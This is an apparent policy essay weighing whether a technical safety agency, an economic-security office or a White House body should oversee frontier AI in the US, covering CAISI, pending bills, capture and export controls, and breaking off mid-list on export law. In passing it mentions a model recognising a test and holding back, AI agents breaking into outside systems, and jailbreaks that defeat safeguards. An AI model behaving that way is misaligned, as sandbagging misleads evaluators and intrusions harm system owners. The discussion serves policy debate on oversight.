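# Who should oversee frontier AI: a technical safety agency, an economic-security office or the White House

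## What AI oversight involves and which offices could do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with AI agents, which are programs that use these models to carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Oversight is the work a government does to check the companies that develop these systems. This work could go to a technical agency with a safety mission, an office that already handles trade, finance or competition, or a coordinating office close to the head of government. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, each kind of office does part of this work, and the arrangement is unsettled. A White House task force on AI began a 120-day review on 15 October 2026, so its report is due around mid-February 2027.

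If a developer builds a model that can break into computer systems without human help, overseeing its release involves measuring how good it is at this, deciding whether the public should have it and, if the developer disagrees, having the legal power to stop the release. The US government faced this problem in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit severe software flaws at scale. A legal briefing on Mondaq names such models as the catalyst for the executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed on 2 June.

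*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes an odd division of work in the handling of Mythos. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, seems to have examined the model days before it went offline. The Commerce Department made the formal decision, using export controls, but the actual choice resulted from a contest among people with access to the president. CAISI's results appear to have had little influence.

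### The six tasks

Oversight breaks down into testing models, setting standards, approving or blocking releases, investigating, punishing, and coordinating the agencies that do the rest.

Testing means finding out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. CAISI does this under voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release. A standard describes how a careful developer measures a danger or secures a system. CAISI also writes standards, and its recent guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation is on the website of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers can ignore such guidance unless a law or contract makes it binding.

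Approval is a much stronger tool because the developer has to wait for an answer. The Food and Drug Administration has this power over new medicines. No American office has a general power to approve AI models, and the June order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can instead choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) calls this an "early look".

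Investigation begins after something has gone wrong, or when an official suspects that it has. It requires someone to tell the government about the incident, and it requires the power to demand documents and testimony. The White House task force still has to work out how AI laboratories should warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the task force, has said the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any AI wrongdoing.

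Punishment can mean a fine, a court order or a prosecution. In the June order, the president told the Attorney General to prioritize using existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into computers (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The instruction does not address whether a developer should have released the tool.

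Coordination is the least visible task and, in Washington, possibly the most contested. Under the June order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) design the voluntary review of new models, while the National Cyber Director and NIST are only consulted, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). NIST, which houses the government's civilian testers, therefore advises on a testing scheme that other agencies lead.

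The tasks of AI oversight don't have to sit in one office. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would have the Commerce Department write the rules and the NSA examine the models. Developers could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, though they could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline. In car safety, one agency does both jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes the cars, analyses and publishes the results and sets the national standards, as the Associated Press notes in a report carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Splitting the tasks lets each agency do what its staff are good at, but the person who decides may be free to ignore the test results, which is roughly what happened with Mythos. Giving one office every task keeps the findings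 and the decision together, but it also concentrates the mistakes there.

### Kinds of office

A technical evaluator is a public body that tests models and reports its findings but cannot compel anyone to act. It employs machine-learning researchers and security specialists to find out what the models can do, and it usually answers to a minister or the head of a larger department. CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are both technical evaluators. Evaluators without legal power can differ considerably in influence. Transformer reports that UK AISI shares its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre, and that its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

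The body becomes a technical regulator if the law gives it a safety mission and compulsory power, meaning the authority to make a company hand over information, change a product or stop a release. Its staff might be much the same. The federal government has a technical regulator for vehicles, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but none for frontier AI.

An economic-security office exists to protect national economic strength and strategic advantage, and it works through export controls, sanctions and the review of foreign investment. It employs lawyers, trade specialists and analysts, and it answers to a cabinet secretary. The American examples are the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Such offices can act quickly. In November 2026 alone, Commerce issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting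 restricted computing power abroad and put seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special export restrictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Treasury, whose role in AI is newer, leads a clearinghouse in which companies and infrastructure operators voluntarily pool their work on finding and patching software flaws, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

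Competition authorities act against monopolies and harmful mergers. The FTC also protects consumers from unfair or deceptive conduct. Its staff are mostly lawyers and economists, and several commissioners, rather than one cabinet secretary, are meant to run it. Much of its work consists of cases about things companies have already done.

Coordinating offices answer directly to the head of government and align the work of other agencies. They have small staffs and usually no regulatory power of their own. U.S. examples are the Office of the National Cyber Director and the task force that Clayton chairs, officially the Super Intelligence Force. Newspapers call the head of such an office a czar, a title that suggests more authority than its holder normally has.

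These types of office can belong to the same department. CAISI, an evaluator, and BIS, an economic-security office, are both part of the Commerce Department and answer to the same secretary.

### Mission conflict, capture and independence

Mission conflict is the strain on an agency told to pursue two aims that can work against each other, such as growth and safety. NIST promotes "U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness", as its partner MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, puts it, and the Commerce Department's stated mission is economic growth and opportunity. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, of War or of State, though each of these has other aims too. The War Department, for example, wants to use the technology. CAISI's own duties also conflict. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards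 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit that looks for dangers in American models is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The two aims ordinarily support each other. Gina Raimondo said as Commerce Secretary in 2024 that "safety fosters innovation", and customers are more willing to buy a product that a competent outsider has checked. But the aims conflict when a test result would delay a large American company's release by two months, and the agency then has to choose which comes first.

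Regulatory capture happens when a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of those it regulates. Unlike mission conflict, which comes from an agency's instructions, capture can develop in an agency with a single, clear mission, through daily contact with the companies, a shared pool of experts and dependence on the industry for information. All of these conditions are present in frontier AI. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and it is hard to see where else a government would find people who know these systems. An evaluator that cannot compel tests is also vulnerable because a developer that dislikes a finding can decline the next test. None of this proves that companies have bent CAISI's findings, but the Associated Press reports that critics worry they could.

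An agency can be independent in three senses, and people who argue about independence often have different ones in mind. Its independence from industry depends on who pays for the tests, who grants access to the models and where its staff work next. It is independent of politicians if they cannot easily dismiss its head or withhold or delay its results. To help secure this, some agencies have removal protection, a legal rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes. An agency is independent of other agencies if no other department controls its budget, its staff or its right to publish.

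CAISI is weak on the last two. In April 2026 the White House removed its newly chosen leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing the news site The Information, describes an October plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. The plan would make these officials more independent of Commerce but less independent of the president. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear politicised findings, while others expect the unit to gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could happen.

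### How CAISI came to its present mission

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced the unit in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was to lead federal work on "AI safety and trust", mainly by evaluating the most advanced models. Its subjects then included the authentication of AI-generated content and, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), algorithmic discrimination and privacy. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out three goals for the institute: to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices and support institutions around it. In June 2025 Raimondo's successor as Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed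 it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The duties listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* no longer contain the word "safety". They direct the unit's testing towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and they add assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. The unit was then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its published duties repeat the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

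So the second renaming changed the vocabulary but not the stated mission. Observers disagreed about how much the first renaming had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the primary role "more or less the same". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. FedScoop was right about the functions, since the testing, the voluntary standards and the agreements with developers all carried over. Later evidence favours Carvao's view of the organisation's purpose. When CAISI's chief of staff presented its focus areas in March 2026, the slides (NIST, 2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy first and the secure deployment of American AI fourth of five.

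Under all three names, the unit has evaluated AI without regulating it. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it, and it has no statute of its own setting out its responsibilities. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In late November, Representative Jay Obernolte still hoped to pass legislation establishing it before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The committee's bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not require developers to follow its recommendations.

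### Who holds which task in December 2026

| Office | Kind | Tasks it holds | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Technical evaluator | Tests models; writes voluntary standards; helps agencies agree on test methods | Nothing |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Economic-security office | Can block exports; investigates and penalises breaches of export rules | Export licences and compliance, with no general power over releases |
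| Treasury | Economic-security office | Co-designs the voluntary pre-release review; leads the software-flaw clearinghouse | Nothing under the June order; its sanctions powers are separate |
| Federal Trade Commission | Competition and consumer authority | Investigates and brings cases | Information and, through legal action, changes in conduct; no approval before release |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinating office | Advises on the pre-release review; co-leads work on the companies' safety accord | Nothing from developers |
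| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating office | Coordinates agencies; recommends policy | Nothing from developers |

The NSA's director also has a role, deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", the category the voluntary review covers, and the Justice Department prosecutes. Some of the checking falls outside government. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that, under an accord leading AI companies signed at the White House in September, the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee to oversee the internal control teams is to meet by 31 January 2027. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor these commitments.

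No federal statute assigns all of this work to any one office. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed safety rules for frontier models among the proposals for the next Congress, and at the start of December Lau and colleagues described one of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, as under revision. Representative Lori Trahan, who is revising it, has complained that the task force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The durability problem is real, because much of the present arrangement rests on executive orders and voluntary agreements, and Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI on his first day in office.

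## The case for a technical safety agency

The case for a technical agency with a safety mission rests on four claims: few people can evaluate a frontier model, those people prefer to work where the mission is technical, developers share more with a body that has no trade or political agenda, and an agency with only one job can't easily hide failing at it. These claims come from different people, and some are much better supported than others.

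### The argument from expertise

The best supported of these claims is that expertise is scarce. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer says outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

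The work needs specialists partly because a reassuring test result is ambiguous. If a model fails to break into a practice network, it may lack the skill, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have recognised the test and held back. An official who receives only the result can't tell which explanation is right.

The evidence that a technical mission attracts experts comes mostly from CAISI. It is small and poorly funded, with about $15 million this year, yet Transformer reports that many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Transformer also expects that a permanent legal footing would help it recruit. Congress seems to think pay matters too, because both of the main House texts on CAISI let the Commerce Secretary hire technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff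 but almost six times its funding, so its larger size may be due more to its budget than to its mission.

It is harder to establish whether developers share more with a neutral technical body. In May 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson called UK AISI the only government agency that Anthropic had trusted with Mythos, according to The Week's *AI*. CAISI seems to have tested the model too, in which case that did not stay true for long. Better evidence comes from the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and its sister model Fable. Both companies list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This might reflect trust, but it might equally reflect UK AISI's larger staff, or CAISI findings that the companies did not publish. Five large developers have also signed testing agreements with CAISI, even though it shares a department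 with the export controllers.

The last claim, that a single mission makes failure visible, underlies the House Science Committee's discussions about moving CAISI out of Commerce. Leaders of an agency that must both promote and check an industry can describe a lenient decision as support for growth, and outsiders will struggle to show that it was wrong. A safety agency doesn't have that excuse if it passes a model that later causes serious harm. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that outsiders can see what the agency found, which CAISI's current position does not guarantee.

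Even if all four claims are true, they support a technical evaluator at least as well as a technical regulator, so they don't show that the agency should have power over developers. The claim about sharing favours an evaluator, since a company may be less candid with a body that can punish it.

### Two earlier proposals

Two older proposals also differ on whether an agency should advise or regulate. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo proposed a small expert body that would advise other agencies, lawmakers and courts on robotics and AI but would not make rules, at least at first. He pointed out that the Department of Transportation had to ask NASA for help in finding out whether software was making Toyota cars accelerate on their own. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a stronger agency that could classify algorithms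 by risk, require disclosure and withhold approval of the most dangerous ones until their developers had shown them to be safe.

CAISI carries on Calo's idea of a shared pool of experts. It helps other agencies and can't command companies. Tutt's idea of sorting by risk continues in current bills, which single out the largest models, usually those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. His proposal to require approval before sale has had less success. Gottheimer's bill comes close to it, but the bills that have advanced furthest leave it out.

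### What the designs could compel

The most modest design, in the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would write CAISI into law inside NIST, where it already is. Under the 16 June text that went to the House Science Committee, the centre would test frontier systems through voluntary agreements and would expressly have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The director would have to consult AI developers before publishing standards and could choose whether to publish evaluations.

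The bill would give the centre some influence inside government. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that, under the bill, CAISI could do something like its present work "but maybe a little bit better", which seems right. But the centre would expire after five years.

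The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, proposes a more ambitious design. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, where it would license private auditors. The draft would apply most heavily to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

1. The developer writes and publishes a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It has to follow this framework.
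2. It hires an auditor that the centre has licensed, and gives the auditor access to its records, staff and systems.
3. Twice a year the auditor reports to the centre on whether the developer kept to its framework and whether the framework is good enough.
4. The developer replies within 30 days, describing what it has done or will do about the findings.
5. If the auditor later learns that an earlier assurance no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the centre.

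The centre could also order extra audits, for example after a serious incident. A developer that refuses an audit, denies access or misrepresents its response would face civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which the Attorney General would pursue in court. A developer that breaks its own framework would face the same maximum penalty.

But the draft contains no penalty for rejecting an auditor's recommendation. A developer could also weaken its framework if it published the new version with a justification within 30 days. The draft therefore compels candour and consistency rather than any particular level of safety, though this is still considerably more than CAISI can compel now. The Week reports that Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House, jointly back mandatory audits of developers' safety claims by expert bodies under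 government supervision.

The draft does not fit the single-mission argument well. It gives the director 27 duties, including detecting synthetic content, working on federal fraud and listing occupations that need AI training. The centre's first stated purpose is to maintain American leadership in AI. The centre could fail at safety while succeeding at most of its other tasks, and it would probably emphasise the successes in its annual report.

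Both House texts would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company has shared with the centre to regulate that company's related activities. This encourages candour, because a developer can report a weakness without giving a regulator evidence against itself. But the office that understands the problem best may then be unable to pass its knowledge to anyone who could act on it. The Great American draft complicates this by having the centre refer matters that arise from audits to the Attorney General, and a company could readily argue that the two provisions conflict.

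The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. According to Transformer, the case for choosing the department is that it has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

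Under the bill, a developer would have to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but would not have to pass them. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could deploy a model even if its results were alarming. The department would send the developer a formal report and could recommend ways to contain the system. Within 360 days it would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licences or a new agency. The bill leaves decisions about control to a later law.

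The case for giving oversight to the Departments of War and State is that they know about military use and diplomacy. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest to giving it to the Department of War, because the bill's examiner, the NSA, is part of that department. It is also the only one of these bills that would generally make the reviewers' recommendations binding on the developer.

Plans for a standalone agency are the least detailed. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* only permits the Commerce Secretary to study whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the department. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat elected to the Senate in November, proposes an independent AI safety agency, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, according to Crowell & Moring.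 The head of an independent agency would presumably need some protection from dismissal. The Great American draft has the Commerce Secretary appoint the director and does not limit the reasons for dismissal.

| Home for the work | Proposal | What developers would have to do | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, inside NIST | *AI Security and Innovation Act* | Nothing; testing is voluntary | Through House committee in June |
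| CAISI, in Commerce but outside NIST | *Great American AI Act* draft | Follow a published framework, report incidents, hire a licensed auditor | Discussion draft; sponsors pursued parts of it separately |
| Energy Department | *AI Risk Evaluation Act* | Hand over code, data and weights on request | In the Senate; sponsors sought a vote in September |
| NSA, under Commerce rules | American AI Security Act | Submit to review and generally carry out recommendations | Referred to House committees in November |
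| Commerce Secretary | FRONTIER Act | Report incidents, accept audits, obey emergency orders | Under revision |
| Independent agency | El-Sayed's framework | Report breaches; other duties unsettled | Proposal by a senator-elect |

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January lapses and has to start again.

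The *AI Security and Innovation Act* had the clearest path to passage. It has sponsors from both parties, and the House Science Committee advanced it a week after its introduction in June, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). But it may not be the bill that Obernolte hoped in November to pass before the deadline. Vedomosti describes that bill as giving CAISI $100 million a year, the same amount as the Great American draft and five times the amount in the committee's text. Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues from both parties introduced a Senate bill to put CAISI into law, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February, MeriTalk reports. A version cleared committee in 2024 but went no further.

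The Great American draft stalled because it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Transformer reports that this all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass it in pieces.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

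In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Several of their members have new proposals. The most developed is probably the revised FRONTIER Act. The version introduced last summer would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan's revision would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not endorsed the changes. Senator Mark Warner has proposed that NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models.

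The FRONTIER Act would give the power to stop a model to a cabinet secretary whose department exists to promote growth. Specialists might establish that the danger is imminent, but someone with a different mission would decide how to respond. Supporters of a technical agency could reasonably see this as little more than a formal version of the Mythos arrangement, though critics could at least hold the secretary to a legal standard.

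Any strong bill also has to get past the president. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects those votes to be hard to win without weakening the rules until they do little. He suggests attaching measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A modest CAISI law could pass that way. A new agency with power over releases seems much less likely to pass before 2029, unless Trump changes his mind or an accident shifts opinion in Congress.

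### What the developers have asked for

Some of the strongest calls for a technical regulator came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences where necessary. Microsoft proposed a similar agency in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* the same month. Google opposed a "Department of AI" and preferred to have a central body such as NIST advise existing regulators.

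When the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI plan in March 2025, the companies' requests were gentler. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, that would exempt participating companies from state AI laws. Anthropic asked the government to keep the institute in Commerce and build on its testing agreements. In September 2026, industry leaders were calling for regulation again. Solender reports that Trump asked on Truth Social when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

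One can read this support as expert testimony, because the people who see the models first think competent outsiders should examine them. Companies also have practical reasons to want a single skilled examiner, which is cheaper to deal with than several unskilled ones and less likely to stop a release because it has misunderstood a result.

The same support can also look like an attempt at capture, because each request could benefit the company making it. A large firm can bear the burden of a licence, but a new rival may not be able to. Replacing state law with voluntary federal testing would swap binding rules for an agreement the company can leave. Olson made a related complaint about the White House's May plan for a working group that included technology executives, saying it would let them "write the rules meant to police them".

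Both readings can be true of the same company, so its motives are a poor guide to whether the design is good. It is more useful to look at which burdensome provisions a developer supports. Asking for voluntary tests reveals little, because the company gives up almost nothing. Support for penalties, for auditors the company can't choose freely, or for publication of unfavourable results would be better evidence that it wants to be checked. The Great American draft partly addresses the worry about rivals by exempting firms with less than $500 million in revenue from its audits. It doesn't address the worry about state law. A bill that gave developers relief from state laws in return for a weak evaluator would benefit them whatever they believed about safety.

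### Judges who used to work for the firms

Expertise is scarce, and if most capable evaluators work for the developers, a technical agency will have to hire from the companies it judges, as CAISI has done. Many of its staff will then expect to return to those companies. Hatheway argues that CAISI's evaluations, however rigorous, "are not independent of industry influence".

Research on other agencies suggests that the effect of this revolving door depends on the kind of work. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the commission had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps because a reputation for toughness was worth money to them. But Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms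 that later hired them.

A model evaluator's job seems closer to a patent examiner's than to a lawyer's. A lawyer can build a reputation on public lawsuits, but an evaluator's most important findings may be confidential, and anyone else would struggle to notice that a test was a little too easy. Both House texts make this worse by restricting what the centre can publish about information companies provide.

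Defenders of a technical agency reply that it couldn't do the work if it excluded people with industry experience. That is a fair point about hiring, but it doesn't address what happens when staff leave. Federal ethics law already bars employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, which should cover shares in a former employer. The Great American draft requires private auditors to show that they are independent of the industry, and the centre would have to revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence. Longer waiting periods before evaluators can join a developer would address the risk that the patent study found, but would also make the jobs harder to fill.

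Hatheway instead proposes a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and stable funding. This would reduce the dependence on a handful of employers and let rival testers check each other's results, but some dependence would remain. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gets early access and some computing credits from the companies it evaluates. Testers would still need someone with the power to insist on access, and that probably has to be a government.

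### An agency with reasons to refuse

A drug regulator that approves a dangerous medicine can expect hearings and headlines. Patients who die while waiting for a good medicine are much harder to count, so the regulator becomes slow. Critics expect an AI safety agency to behave the same way, and they cite the American nuclear regulator's reputation for caution. The agency's record wouldn't show harm from delay, such as a hospital going without a useful model for six months, so the single mission that supporters favor would make only one kind of failure visible.

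I think this is the most serious objection to a full technical regulator. It is much weaker against most of the proposed designs, because they don't let the agency block anything. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that hands over what the department asks for can release its model whatever the results. The FRONTIER Act limits emergency orders to imminent catastrophic risk, and Gottheimer's bill allows release if the reviewers miss their deadline. Under the definitions in the Great American draft, auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so an auditor who ignored the benefits would be doing the job wrongly.

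The events of 2026 also suggest that doing without a safety agency does not prevent delays. The administration held up GPT-5.6 and blocked Mythos and Fable, with CAISI only peripherally involved. The government could still stop companies without a technical agency in charge, and the companies knew less about what evidence would get a decision reversed.

### Findings that nobody has to follow

If the agency can't block a release, it may not matter how good its tests are. Hatheway thinks that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences, and CAISI's experience with Mythos supports her view.

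Supporters can point to UK AISI, which has influence without regulatory power. According to Transformer, it routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies overlook, and developers have reason to fix a flaw once a competent evaluator has shown it to them. An evaluator can therefore change what companies do when it finds a specific problem that is easy to fix, such as a trick that defeats a safeguard, but it has much less influence when it finds that a profitable model should not be released at all.

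The objection is therefore right about the hardest cases, but the evaluator itself doesn't necessarily need the power to block. Another office could hold that power, with a duty to obtain the evaluator's findings before using it and to publish its reasons if it departs from them. None of the main bills quite does this. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* gives the director a place in White House discussions. But CAISI's head was already holding technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials during the Mythos dispute, while the Treasury Secretary and the president's chief of staff pressed Commerce on whether to reopen access.

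## The case for an economic-security or trade authority

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of the most capable AI models offline with a single letter, which CAISI could not have done. Part of the case for an economic-security office is therefore that it would use powers the government already has. Supporters can also argue, more ambitiously, that safety and national advantage are so closely linked that one office should weigh them together.

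### What these offices bring

Speed is the easiest advantage to show. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released the models. A new regulator would need a statute, a budget, staff and rules before it could act.

Economic-security offices can also handle secrets. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish, and evidence that a foreign intelligence service wants the model will usually be classified. Commerce and the Treasury employ people with security clearances, receive intelligence reports and work under laws that keep companies' filings confidential.

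They also see more of the competition than a testing agency would. Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, licenses exports of advanced chips. The Treasury chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment and, since January 2025, has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Together they can learn which Chinese developers are getting chips and who finances them, which matters to decisions about releases. If a Chinese company will publish a similar model next month, keeping an American model off the market gives defenders only about a month, at some cost to the American company. A safety agency might not know the Chinese model was coming, or might not think it relevant.

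The more ambitious argument is that losing the AI race is itself a safety risk if a rival government would misuse the most capable systems or build them with weaker safeguards. An agency that considers only the harm from releasing a model would miss that risk. If separate agencies handle the two concerns, someone in the White House still has to weigh one against the other, perhaps in a hurry. Japan moved towards a single office in 2025, when it gave one minister responsibility for both AI strategy and economic security.

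This argument works only if restrictions on release threaten the lead, and they may not, because a developer can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. Restrictions are more likely to do damage by driving away customers. In a letter of 3 August published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators warned that buyers who can't rely on access to American models will turn to Chinese ones. They wrote that the share price of one Chinese lab on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June order. One share price is weak evidence, but the senators' reasoning is awkward for Commerce, because they accepted the premise about China and argued that the administration's unpredictable restrictions had made Chinese models look more dependable.

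### Bessent's position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued much of this case in public. Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he told the House Financial Services Committee the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI, with innovation and security considered together. He said that he manages the relationship with China on AI and that it mattered "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". The Treasury became involved through banking. It began asking large financial institutions about AI risks in March, and that work fed into its clearinghouse for software flaws, which Bessent calls Project Gold Eagle.

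He also told the committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation." He instead proposed expanding open models, whose weights anyone can download.

The worry about capture is reasonable, given what large developers have asked for, but it is a weak reason to prefer the Treasury or Commerce, because both departments deal with large companies constantly. Open models also fit badly with Bessent's other aims. Export rules generally don't cover software its maker has published, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the most capable models became open, an economic-security office could do very little about them.

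*Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported on 22 September that three sources saw Bessent emerging as a frontrunner for the new post. Two days earlier he had led talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, where the American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI safety problems. On 25 September Trump posted that Bessent "doesn't want to" be czar and was doing too well at the Treasury to move, according to Reuters' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*.

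Bessent has kept considerable influence without the title. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but when it issued its November rule on Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, its press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

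### How export law reaches a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over goods, software and technology that leave the United States. Commerce has to complete several steps before it can apply that power to a model.

1. The law has to cover the model. Commerce had previously extended controls to weights, but according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not name that item in his June letter.
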